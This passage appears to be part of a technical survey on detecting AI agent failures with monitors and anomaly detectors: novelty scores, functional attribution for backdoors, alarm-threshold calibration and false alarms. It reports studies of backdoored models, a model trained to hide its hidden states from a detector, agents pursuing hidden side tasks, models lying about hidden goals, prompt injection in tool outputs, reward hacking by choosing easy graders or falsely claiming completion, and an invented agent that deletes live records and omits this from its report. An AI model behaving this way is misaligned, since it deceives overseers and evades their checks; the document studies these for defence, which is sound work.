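Training on a wider range of failures helped more than measuring novelty did. For each of the seven failures, Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on the original data and the other six failures. Recall on the omitted failures averaged 52%, compared with 38% from adding the Mahalanobis distance to the original guard model. Recall rose to 41% on hidden tool use and 82% on scheming.

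Part of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, since learning about one kind of function-calling deception helps with the other. To account for this, Feng and colleagues also trained guard models on one extra failure each and counted a case as caught if any of them flagged it. A single model trained on all six did clearly better on scheming and hidden tool use, but about the same on most of the other failures. Insecure code remained almost undetected, at 1.9%. Developers therefore have good reason to collect more examples of misconduct, but can't rely on them to catch kinds they haven't foreseen.

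### False alarms on harmless novelty

A novelty score rises for harmless surprises as well as harmful ones. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) describes a detector that scores an employee's day by how badly a language model predicts the activity log, and cautions that a high score doesn't by definition mean malicious intent. An employee covering for a sick colleague, for instance, might have a very unusual day.

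Feng and colleagues tested for false alarms by translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, it flagged 10.9%, and with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. The target of 1% false alarms applied only to conversations similar to the training data. If 5% of a service's conversations were harmless but new in this way, its overall false alarm rate with the Mahalanobis distance would be about 6%.

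Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the distance detector's reference set reduced the false alarms to 7.6%, and average recall on misconduct stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can have a large effect because the Mahalanobis distance depends on the variance in each direction. Suppose a reference set has 10,000 vectors, with a variance of 0.01 in a direction where Swahili texts lie 5 units from the mean. Their squared distance in that direction is 25/0.01 = 2,500. Adding 20 Swahili texts raises the variance to about 0.06, and the squared distance falls to about 420.

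This repair works only after someone has noticed the false alarms and checked that the conversations are harmless. Another unfamiliar language could cause the same problem. The repair could also weaken the detector, because anything else that differs from the reference set in the same direction, such as a harmful conversation in Swahili, will now look less unusual. MOOD contains no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the unchanged recall figure can't rule this out.

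### Whose hidden states?

In MOOD, the hidden states came from the guard model as it read a transcript, not from the assistant that wrote the replies. The distance therefore measures how unfamiliar the conversation is to the guard model, so it could miss an assistant that lies through an unusual internal process but produces a transcript the guard model processes normally.

A guard model has the practical advantage of working even when a company can't access the agent's internals. But the result depends on which model reads the transcript. When Feng and colleagues took the hidden states from the original Gemma model, before its training as a guard, average recall was 39.4% instead of 44.8%. Training to separate safe from unsafe conversations apparently made the hidden states more useful. It may also have erased distinctions that the training didn't require, much as the classifier in an earlier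 example gave dogs and cats similar vectors.

MOOD is therefore good evidence about adding novelty detection to a guard model, but only indirect evidence about mechanistic anomaly detection. A direct test would involve recording an agent's own hidden states while the agent misbehaved.

### Comparing mechanisms by changing the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares how a model handles two inputs by making many small changes to the model's weights, rather than by comparing its hidden states. It measures how each change affects the loss for each input, where the loss measures how improbable the model finds a given output. If the two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, the same changes should raise or lower both losses.

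The method has four steps.

1. Record the unchanged model's output $\hat{y}$ for the new input $x$, and do the same for each trusted input.
2. Create a series of slightly altered models with weights $w$. Random changes move the weights around, while two other forces keep them close to the original and keep performance on ordinary data good.
3. Compute each altered model's loss on the recorded outputs, which gives a series of losses for every input.
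4. Correlate the new input's series with the series of each trusted input, and average the results. A low average sets off the alarm.

With $n$ trusted inputs $z_i$ and loss $\ell$, the score is

$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_w\left(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\right)$$

Suppose four altered models have losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 on a trusted input. On a new input, their losses are 2, 6, 4 and 8. The two sets of losses rise and fall together, and their correlation is 1. On another input, the losses are 3, 1, 1 and 3. Their correlation with the losses on the trusted input is 0, which suggests that the model handles this input differently.

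Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this should expose hidden behaviour. A hidden behaviour that relied on weights important to ordinary performance would probably damage that performance, and testers would notice. It should therefore rely mostly on combinations of weights that matter little for ordinary inputs. Changing those combinations affects the loss on the hidden behaviour but hardly affects the trusted losses, so the correlation is low. They were able to check this in a small image network, which fitted the theory but only narrowly met their condition for detection.

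The argument applies better to a planted behaviour than to some kinds of deception, because the correlation might stay high if an agent writes false reports in much the same way as true ones.

Most of the experiments concern backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Functional attribution detected them almost perfectly in language models. It also worked on a model trained to make its hidden states look normal to a Mahalanobis detector, where detectors based on hidden states were less accurate. Hidden states can therefore look normal even when the mechanism isn't. But that model wasn't trained to evade functional attribution, so the result doesn't show how well the method would withstand an attack designed against it.

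The language-model tests were also easy in one respect, because the triggered models always produced the same abusive sentence. It was unlike any trusted output, so a simple text filter would have caught it. The image tests avoided this problem because a triggered image received an ordinary label. On those tests, the method outperformed existing defences on average.

A test with the quirky models is closer to the original idea, since the possible outputs are "True" and "False" for both Alice and Bob. With only Alice's addition questions as trusted cases, the method separated Alice's cases from Bob's perfectly. However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, there were only two names, and this version of the method examined all the questions as a batch. The test therefore lacked the complications that had made the task difficult for earlier detectors.

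Functional attribution takes far more computation than a distance score. On a 2-billion-parameter model, it took about 12 seconds per input with 1,000 altered models, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods based on hidden states. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it took 26 seconds. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest checking every input with a fast hidden-state monitor and using functional attribution only on the inputs the monitor flags.

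The method also needs trusted examples in which both the output and the way the model produced it are normal. In the image tests, a few bad examples did limited damage, and detection declined gradually as the share of trusted images containing the same trigger rose to 5%. Trusted examples would be harder to find for an agent. A log of successful sessions isn't enough, because the agent may have cheated in some of them without anyone noticing.

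## Setting the alarm threshold

AUROC describes how well a detector ranks cases, but an alarm uses a single threshold, usually one that very few harmless cases cross. Suppose 5% of harmless cases score above every bad case and the other 95% score below every bad case. The AUROC is 0.95. But any threshold low enough to catch a bad case also flags 5% of the harmless ones, so an operator who can tolerate flagging only 1% will catch no bad cases. Now suppose another detector scores 60% of bad cases above every harmless case and can't tell the remaining 40% from harmless ones. Its AUROC is only 0.8, but it can catch 60% of bad cases without any false alarms.

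### Four tests of hidden-state alarms

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines in four settings how often this problem arises with monitors that read hidden states.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | When it reads the hidden states | What counts as one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Whether the stakes are high | When the input arrives | One input |
| Refusals | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | Before the reply begins | One request |
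| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey an instruction that an attacker planted in a tool's output | Just after the agent reads the planted instruction | One attack scenario, attempted ten times |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent working in a web browser will fail its task | Before each browser action | One task template |

The high-stakes inputs come from McKenzie and colleagues' study. Both agents run on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

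In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that reads only text, one that reads only hidden states and one that combines the two. Gao set the highest false positive rate that the operator would accept at 5% or 10%. None of the monitors met Gao's requirement for a useful alarm, which was to catch at least 80% of bad cases at both limits.

### False alarms add up over a task

An agent may take many steps to finish a task, and a monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the false positive rate is 5% per step and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of $n$ steps is

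$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.95^{10} \approx 0.401$$

for $p = 0.05$ and $n = 10$. So 40.1% of harmless ten-step tasks set off the alarm, and with 20 steps the figure is 64.2%. To keep the rate at 5% per task, the operator would need a rate of about 0.5% per step for ten steps and 0.026% for 200 steps.

The false alarm rate per step doesn't determine the rate per task, because false alarms within a task are rarely independent. Consider ten-step tasks with a 5% false alarm rate per step. If an odd file name raises the score at every step, the false alarms all fall in the same few tasks, and the rate per task could be as low as 5%. If no two false alarms fall in the same task, the rate per task is 50%.

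The remedy is to calibrate on whole tasks. The operator records the highest step score from each harmless calibration task and sets the threshold using those maxima. A task with step scores of 2, 7 and 4 contributes only the 7. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for solutions to mathematics problems and for conversations, counting a false alarm if any step of a harmless sequence crosses the threshold.

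A monitor's accuracy on individual steps can overstate how well it would work for an operator. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether the model says something it believes to be false. On SHADE-Arena, where agents pursue a hidden side task alongside their official one, the best probes had an excellent AUROC of 0.987 for individual steps. But if a threshold flagged 1% of harmless steps independently, about 39% of harmless 50-step tasks would contain at least one false alarm.

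Gao's AgentDojo test goes further and treats ten attempts at the same scenario as one case. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt crosses the threshold, and as a catch if any unsafe attempt does. This suits a system that may retry a task, but is demanding for an agent that runs once. When Gao kept only one attempt per scenario and recalibrated, the text monitor caught five of 14 bad cases at the 5% budget. With all ten attempts, it caught two of 38. The two results use different sets of bad cases, so they don't isolate the effect of retries. They do show that a threshold has to match the way people will use the agent.

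### How many harmless cases are enough

If the threshold is set at the score that 5% of harmless calibration cases exceed, the true false positive rate can still be above 5%. The calibration scores are a random sample, so the threshold is about as likely to be slightly too low as slightly too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times, with about 500 harmless cases each time, and the true rate stayed below 5% in only about half of the simulations.

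To be more certain, the operator can set the threshold at the highest score among $n$ harmless cases. The true false positive rate will exceed $\alpha$ only if none of the $n$ cases came from the top $\alpha$ of harmless scores, which has a probability of $(1-\alpha)^n$. Keeping this probability at or below $\delta$ requires

$$n \geq \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, this method needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, because $0.95^{58}$ is 0.051 and $0.95^{59}$ is 0.048. With fewer, it can't certify a 5% rate with 95% confidence at any threshold. Stricter rates need many more cases.

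| False positive rate to certify | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are numbers of tasks, so a session with 1,000 steps counts once. A company with a large archive of ordinary chats can meet the strictest requirement. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, sets its thresholds so that the classifiers refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection. But a team that has just deployed an agent for a new job may not have even 59 checked sessions.

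The minimum number of cases is enough to set a threshold, but that threshold will usually be stricter than necessary. If it is the highest of 59 harmless scores, the false positive rate averages 1/60, or 1.7%, so the operator gives up recall that a 5% budget would allow. Larger calibration sets permit lower thresholds. For the same 5% budget, Gao could use the second-highest score with 100 cases and the twelfth-highest with 372.

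Schirmer and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, which requires the false positive rate to be within budget only on average over possible calibration sets. If $n$ harmless cases have an observed false positive rate of $\hat{R}$, the threshold must satisfy

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

With $\hat{R} = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, 19 cases are enough. But if the threshold is set at the highest of 19 scores, there is a 38% chance ($0.95^{19}$) that the true rate is above 5%. This might be acceptable to someone who sets up many monitors and cares about their average, but a hospital with one monitor has more reason to want the stronger guarantee.

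### High AUROC, low recall

The table gives the main results from Gao, with the false positive rates that the thresholds produced on test cases.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Recall, 5% budget | False alarms, 5% budget | Recall, 10% budget | False alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, combined | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
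| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, hidden state at last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, average hidden state | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, hidden state at last token | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The AgentDojo monitor with the highest AUROC, which averages the hidden states over the whole prompt, caught none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% budget. It raised no false alarms either, so its threshold was higher than every score in the test. Its AUROC is for single attempts and its recall is for ten-attempt cases, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

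Three different problems lie behind these results, and each needs a different remedy.

The ST-WebAgentBench calibration set had only 23 harmless task templates, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% budget, so Gao set no threshold. A false positive rate of zero would not be a success here, because the alarm would never go off. A shortage of cases probably also lowered recall on the high-stakes inputs. Their calibration set had 69 harmless cases, so the threshold for the 5% budget was the highest score in the set. That threshold produced false alarms on only 0.7% of harmless test inputs. More calibration data might have justified a lower threshold that caught more high-stakes inputs.

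The refusal test had 372 harmless calibration cases, but many requests the model later refused scored no higher than requests it answered. Even when Gao dropped the 95% confidence requirement and used an ordinary 5% threshold, the hidden-state monitor caught only 74.8% of refusals. More calibration cases would improve the choice of threshold but leave the scores unchanged, so fixing the overlap requires a better monitor.

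Gao trained the refusal probe to rank well only where the false positive rate is at most 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A developer who chose between the two probes by AUROC would have picked the worse alarm for that budget. The approach isn't reliable, though, since a version for the 5% budget lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%, and Gao had already seen the test results when trying it.

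**Changed conditions.** On AgentDojo, three of the four thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of harmless cases produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. The monitor that reads the last token's hidden state raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%. The guarantee requires independent draws from one source, a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability, but the test cases involved different user tasks from the calibration cases. Cases that share a user task may also resemble each other, in which case the 100 calibration cases provided less evidence than 100 independent cases would have.

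*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a similar failure in detectors that read records of an agent's tool calls instead of hidden states. Hiding all tool names at test time, to imitate an agent with entirely new tools, raised one detector's false positive rate from 19% to 66% and another's from 4.5% to 74%. Training with some tool names missing largely prevented this for the second detector. Another test left a whole domain, such as banking or email, out of training, then reset the first detector's threshold using 200 unlabelled sessions from that domain. The average false positive rate still ranged from 22% to 31%.

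An overall false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups. In Gao's AgentDojo test, both of the text monitor's false alarms at the 5% budget came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, giving a false positive rate of 14% on harmless Slack cases, compared with 2.7% on harmless cases overall. At that budget, none of the three main monitors caught a bad case outside Slack.

Gao's study is too small to show how often hidden-state alarms fail in general. The AgentDojo test had 38 bad cases, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, and it used one type of attack. Both agent tests used the same 7-billion-parameter model and read the same layer, so larger models or better probes might do better. Gao already knew earlier results on the data used for the high-stakes and refusal tests. The refusal test also shared 207 of its 969 requests with the training set, although recall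 fell only slightly when Gao left them out, to 70.7% and 77.4%. Gao also chose the 80% requirement, and many useful alarms might not need to meet it. The study is stronger evidence that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, since a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that.

### When bad cases are rare

Even a threshold that achieves its target false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when bad tasks are rare. Suppose an agent performs 100,000 tasks, of which 100 are bad, and the alarm has a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 1% per task. That recall is close to the 43% that McKenzie and colleagues' probe achieved at the same false positive rate. On average, the alarm would flag 45 bad tasks and 999 good ones.

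| | Tasks | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 45% | 45 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 1% | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 1,044 |

Only 45 of the 1,044 alarms, about 4%, are real. The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If a fraction $\pi$ of tasks is bad, it equals

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

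For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.045%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require testing on at least 6,650 harmless tasks.

A precision of 4% can be acceptable if the bad tasks are harmful enough. If each review takes ten minutes, someone can check all 1,044 alarms in about 174 hours and find 45 bad tasks. That time is well spent if each task would have destroyed a company's records, but not if each would have misspelled a customer's name. Instead of setting a fixed limit on false alarms, an operator can assign a weight to each type of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds this way, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

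Test sets usually hide the problem of false alarms because they contain so many bad cases. In the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Their own detector, which used the tools an agent called and simple features such as the number of calls, had an AUROC of 0.879. At its chosen threshold, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one (a precision of 7.6%).

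Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the agent handles. This detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions chosen because they are hard to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. In computer security, where legitimate work often resembles an attack, precision is likely to be closer to the lower figure.

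Large language models used as monitors also have this problem. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on a synthetic benchmark.

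### What hidden states can add to the text

If an alarm based on hidden states is so hard to calibrate, an operator might ask what it offers over a monitor that reads the transcript. In principle, the answer can be nothing. Let $O$ be all the text a model has received, and let $Y$ be the outcome the monitor has to predict. The model computes its hidden state from the text, so $A = f(O)$, where $f$ stands for the model's fixed calculations. Anyone who has the text and knows the model can compute $A$ too. Once $O$ is known, $A$ therefore provides no further information about $Y$:

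$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much learning $A$ would reduce uncertainty about $Y$. Gao adds that any rule $h$ that turns hidden states into alarms also gives a rule that turns text into alarms, since $h(A) = h(f(O))$. An ideal reader of the text would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the hidden states.

Real monitors aren't ideal readers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original for anyone with unlimited computing power, but almost none that an ordinary reader can use. Decryption adds no information in the usual sense, yet makes the message useful. They define the usable information that $X$ provides about $Y$ as

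$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of prediction methods available, and each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average error, measured in negative log-probability, that those methods can achieve without $X$ or with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information, and processing can't increase it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers, processing can increase it greatly. A linear classifier given raw word counts may be unable to tell a threat from a joke, but it may succeed with hidden states in which a large model has already done most of the work.

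The gains in Gao's study fit this explanation. At the 5% budget, adding hidden states to the text monitor raised recall by 26 percentage points on the high-stakes inputs, where the text monitor used only word features. The gain was 11 points on refusals, where the text monitor was stronger because it also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Hidden states added nothing on AgentDojo, where the text monitor used similar forecasts. The gain thus partly reflects how good the text monitor is, although these settings also differ in other ways. Oldfield and colleagues found that a model's original computation was barely more useful than a replay of the same conversation, which also fits this explanation.

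The argument also requires the reader to have all the text and to know which model produced it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a case that doesn't meet these requirements, using two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. One was trained to have the goal, so its denial is a lie, while the other's denial is honest. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and the text doesn't show which denial is the lie. A probe on the hidden states separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. The hidden states contain effects of each model's weights that are missing from the transcript.

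Missing text may also explain part of the probes' advantage on SHADE-Arena, where they had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor had 0.977. The text monitors were given the agent's actions but not its system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The hidden states could reflect those instructions. An overseer may lack the same text in practice, so the advantage can still be useful.

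The better reason to use hidden states is often that they require little extra computation, since the agent produces them anyway. Gao found that recording them caused no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay when the model processed eight at once. Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed about as well overall as prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a cascade of a probe and a small classifier resisted attacks better than the small classifier alone, using about a hundredth of the computation with the same 0.1% refusal rate.

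## When an agent should stop and ask a person

An AI agent works in a loop, writing an action, such as a command, and receiving the result as part of its next input. An operator can still withhold a chatbot's reply after it sets off an alarm, but if an agent's alarm comes one step late, the agent may already have deleted the database or sent the email. The last safe moment to stop a command is after the model has written it but before the surrounding software runs it. The hidden states for the whole command exist by then, so a detector can read them and hold the command back.

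### Little time, and a price for every pause

The agent's loop also changes what a detector measures. An early mistake produces error messages and odd results, which enter the agent's input and push its later hidden states away from the reference set. A novelty score may therefore rise as a result of a mistake, too late to help prevent it.

Failures often develop too quickly for much evidence to build up. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested monitors on 771 failed runs from an existing collection. These monitors used visible signs, such as an agent's text and tool calls, not its hidden states. The best one caught 51% of the failures that had at least nine steps to develop, but these were only 7% of all failures. It caught none of the 61% that had three steps or fewer.

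Stopping early and often has a cost too. Let $q$ be the probability that the next action is harmful, $L$ the loss it would cause, $e$ the chance that a reviewer would prevent it, and $c$ the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

$$q\,e\,L > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q > \frac{c}{eL}$$

Suppose a question costs $20 of somebody's time and reviewers stop 80% of harmful actions. If an agent is about to delete records that would cost $200 to restore from a backup, it should ask only when the risk of a mistake is above 12.5%. If there is no backup and the loss would be $500,000, it should ask when the risk is above 0.005%. No detector in the earlier sections could show that a risk is that low, so the agent should ask before every such deletion, whatever the detector's score.

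### One mistake, four signals

Consider an invented episode in which a user asks a coding agent to remove expired accounts from a test database.

1. The agent opens a settings file in a rare format.
2. It finds the database's address there. A colleague changed the address last week, and it now points to the live customer database.
3. It writes a command to delete all accounts older than a year.
4. The software runs the command, which deletes 48,000 accounts instead of the usual 200.
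5. The agent reports that the expired accounts are gone and doesn't mention the number.

An alarm has to go off by step 3 to save the accounts.

To use a neighbour method, the developer would first label the steps of past sessions by how they turned out. The nearest neighbours of the deletion command would probably be earlier, harmless deletions from test databases, so the command's credibility would be high. A person who looked at those neighbours might still notice that their addresses differed from the one in the command.

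The Mahalanobis distance would probably rise at step 1, because of the harmless file format, and again when the number 48,000 appears. The command itself is routine. If the developer had added rare file formats to the reference set after earlier false alarms, there would be no warning at step 1 either.

Comparing layers is unlikely to help. The agent is consistently wrong about which database it is using, so its predictions would probably stop changing at the usual layers.

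A probe for high stakes has the best chance at step 3. If the address contains "prod", a common label for a live system, the hidden states may well encode that the database is live, and the probe could respond. If the address is just a string of digits, nothing in the agent's input distinguishes the live database from the test copy. A deception probe would be relevant only at step 5, and it might miss a report that leaves out a fact without stating a falsehood.

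A simple program that looked up the address in a list of live systems would catch the mistake every time, because the list contains a fact that the agent lacks.

### The coin that the agent did not see

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2024) shows the same problem in a small game-playing agent. The agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent tended to ignore it and run on to the right-hand wall.

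The researchers let the agent ask for help from an expert, a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. When asked, the expert chose the first agent's next move. The researchers tested five rules for when to ask, all based on the first agent's scores or probabilities for its possible moves, on 1,000 levels each. Every rule did better than never asking. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

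Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that scores vectors by their distance from a central point. It worked better on the agent's hidden states than on the raw images, but no better than asking at random. Asking at random clearly beat the five rules based on the agent's moves, probably because it brings in the expert early. An agent that asks with 10% probability at each step has an 88% chance of asking at least once in its first 20 steps.

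To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. Both did far better than the other methods. The controller that saw the game's images called the expert on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never when it was out of view. The controller that saw only the agent's hidden states called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% of steps with it out of view. It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where the coin often was.

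Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's hidden states don't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because a controller that does well by asking for help near ledges would gain little from using a faint trace of the coin. Late layers may also have dropped information that earlier ones contained. But the conclusion fits the training, since the agent never needed to locate the coin.

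If so, a better formula could not have solved the problem, because a model can't signal that something is unfamiliar if it doesn't encode that thing. Similarly, no formula could separate the dogs from the cats when a classifier gave them the same vectors.

Language models learn from text about many subjects, so they probably encode much more of a situation than the CoinRun agent did. Some evidence suggests that they also encode whether to ask. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) took its labels from the moments when a supervisor had to step in, and located the decision to ask or act inside the agent in all five eligible cases. These were laboratory interventions, not records of real supervisors at work. The paper also treats unnecessary questions as a drawback. If a user says to send the draft addressed to Sam and there is only one such draft, a question wastes the user's time.

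### Earlier warnings from robots

Newer evidence from robots is more encouraging. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses two detectors to monitor such a model for signs that it will fail its task, and neither detector needs examples of failure.

One detector uses the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer. The model plans $H$ moves at a time and has one token for each, so the detector fits a separate mean and covariance for every token position $s$. Its score is the largest of the squared distances:

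$$\max_{s}\; (h_s-\mu_s)^\top(\Sigma_s+\lambda I)^{-1}(h_s-\mu_s)$$

A single strange token can therefore set off the alarm.

The other detector checks whether successive plans agree. The robot carries out only the first few moves of a plan before the model makes a new one, so each plan partly overlaps in time with the next. Repeated disagreement where they overlap suggests that the robot is behaving erratically.

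Seligmann and colleagues tested both detectors on six real tasks with two models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and X-VLA, with about 80 attempts per combination. The table shows four of the results. The first number in each cell is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The second is the share of the attempt that had passed before the alarm, summarised over many thresholds, with a missed failure counting as 1.

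| Task and model | Distance | Agreement between plans | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 1.00, 0.20 | 1.00, 0.25 | 1.00, 0.21 |
| Blocks, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.73, 0.31 | 0.95, 0.24 | 0.81, 0.27 |
| Drawer, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.69, 0.45 | 0.62, 0.53 | 0.68, 0.47 |
| Cups, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.58, 0.52 | 0.60, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.49 |

The distance detector often gave earlier warnings than checking the plans when the two were equally accurate, as in the kitchen task. It also did well when the robot kept retrying the same movement, which produces plans that agree. Using both was the safest choice across tasks, although on Blocks it did worse than checking the plans alone. Together they added only 1.3% to 2.2% to the model's planning time.

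These alarms come well before an attempt ends, but not necessarily before the damage. Seligmann and colleagues deliberately didn't mark when each attempt went wrong, partly because the robots could try again. An alarm a quarter of the way through could still come after the robot has broken a cup. As with the coding agent's routine deletion, the detectors can also miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions, since its hidden states and plans may both look normal.

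### The same signal in different circumstances

A probe for misconduct can also be hard to interpret once a model starts to act. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. The agents played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, modified so that they could cheat in ways such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished.

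Researchers trained versions of the model Qwen on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. A classifier then gave each version's hidden states a reward-hacking score between 0 and 1.

| Reward-hacking share of the training examples | Average internal score | Actions that exploited the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 45.0% |
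| All | 0.97 | 1.9% |

The version with the highest internal score rarely cheated, while the version trained on an even mixture cheated in almost half its actions. A fixed threshold on the score would therefore have been a poor way to decide which agent to stop.

Wilhelm and Kao also tried to predict each agent's next action. They measured average precision, which equals the share of bad cases for random guessing. For bad actions in general, the internal score improved on guessing by only 0.020. Adding the model's uncertainty and facts about its circumstances, such as its previous action, raised the gain to 0.164.

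This comparison makes the internal score look worse than it is, because "bad actions" included invalid and clumsy moves unrelated to cheating. For explicit cheating, the score alone gained 0.109 and the version with context gained 0.111. When the researchers flagged the riskiest 20% of steps, the score alone caught 68% of the exploits and the version with context caught 60%. So context helped mainly to detect bad actions other than cheating. A monitor should still know which harmful actions are available, because an agent can't choose an easy grader where none exists.

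### A correct alarm can make things worse

Predicting failure accurately is useful only if the response to the prediction helps. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (*The Intervention Paradox*, 2026) trained a small language model to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's input. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed. HotPotQA contains questions that require several facts, and GAIA contains varied tasks for an AI assistant.

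| Tasks and agent | No intervention | Best intervention | Worst intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |

Interventions rescue some tasks that would have failed and spoil some that would have succeeded. If $p$ is the failure rate without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that it rescues and $d$ the share of successes that it spoils, the change in the success rate is

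$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

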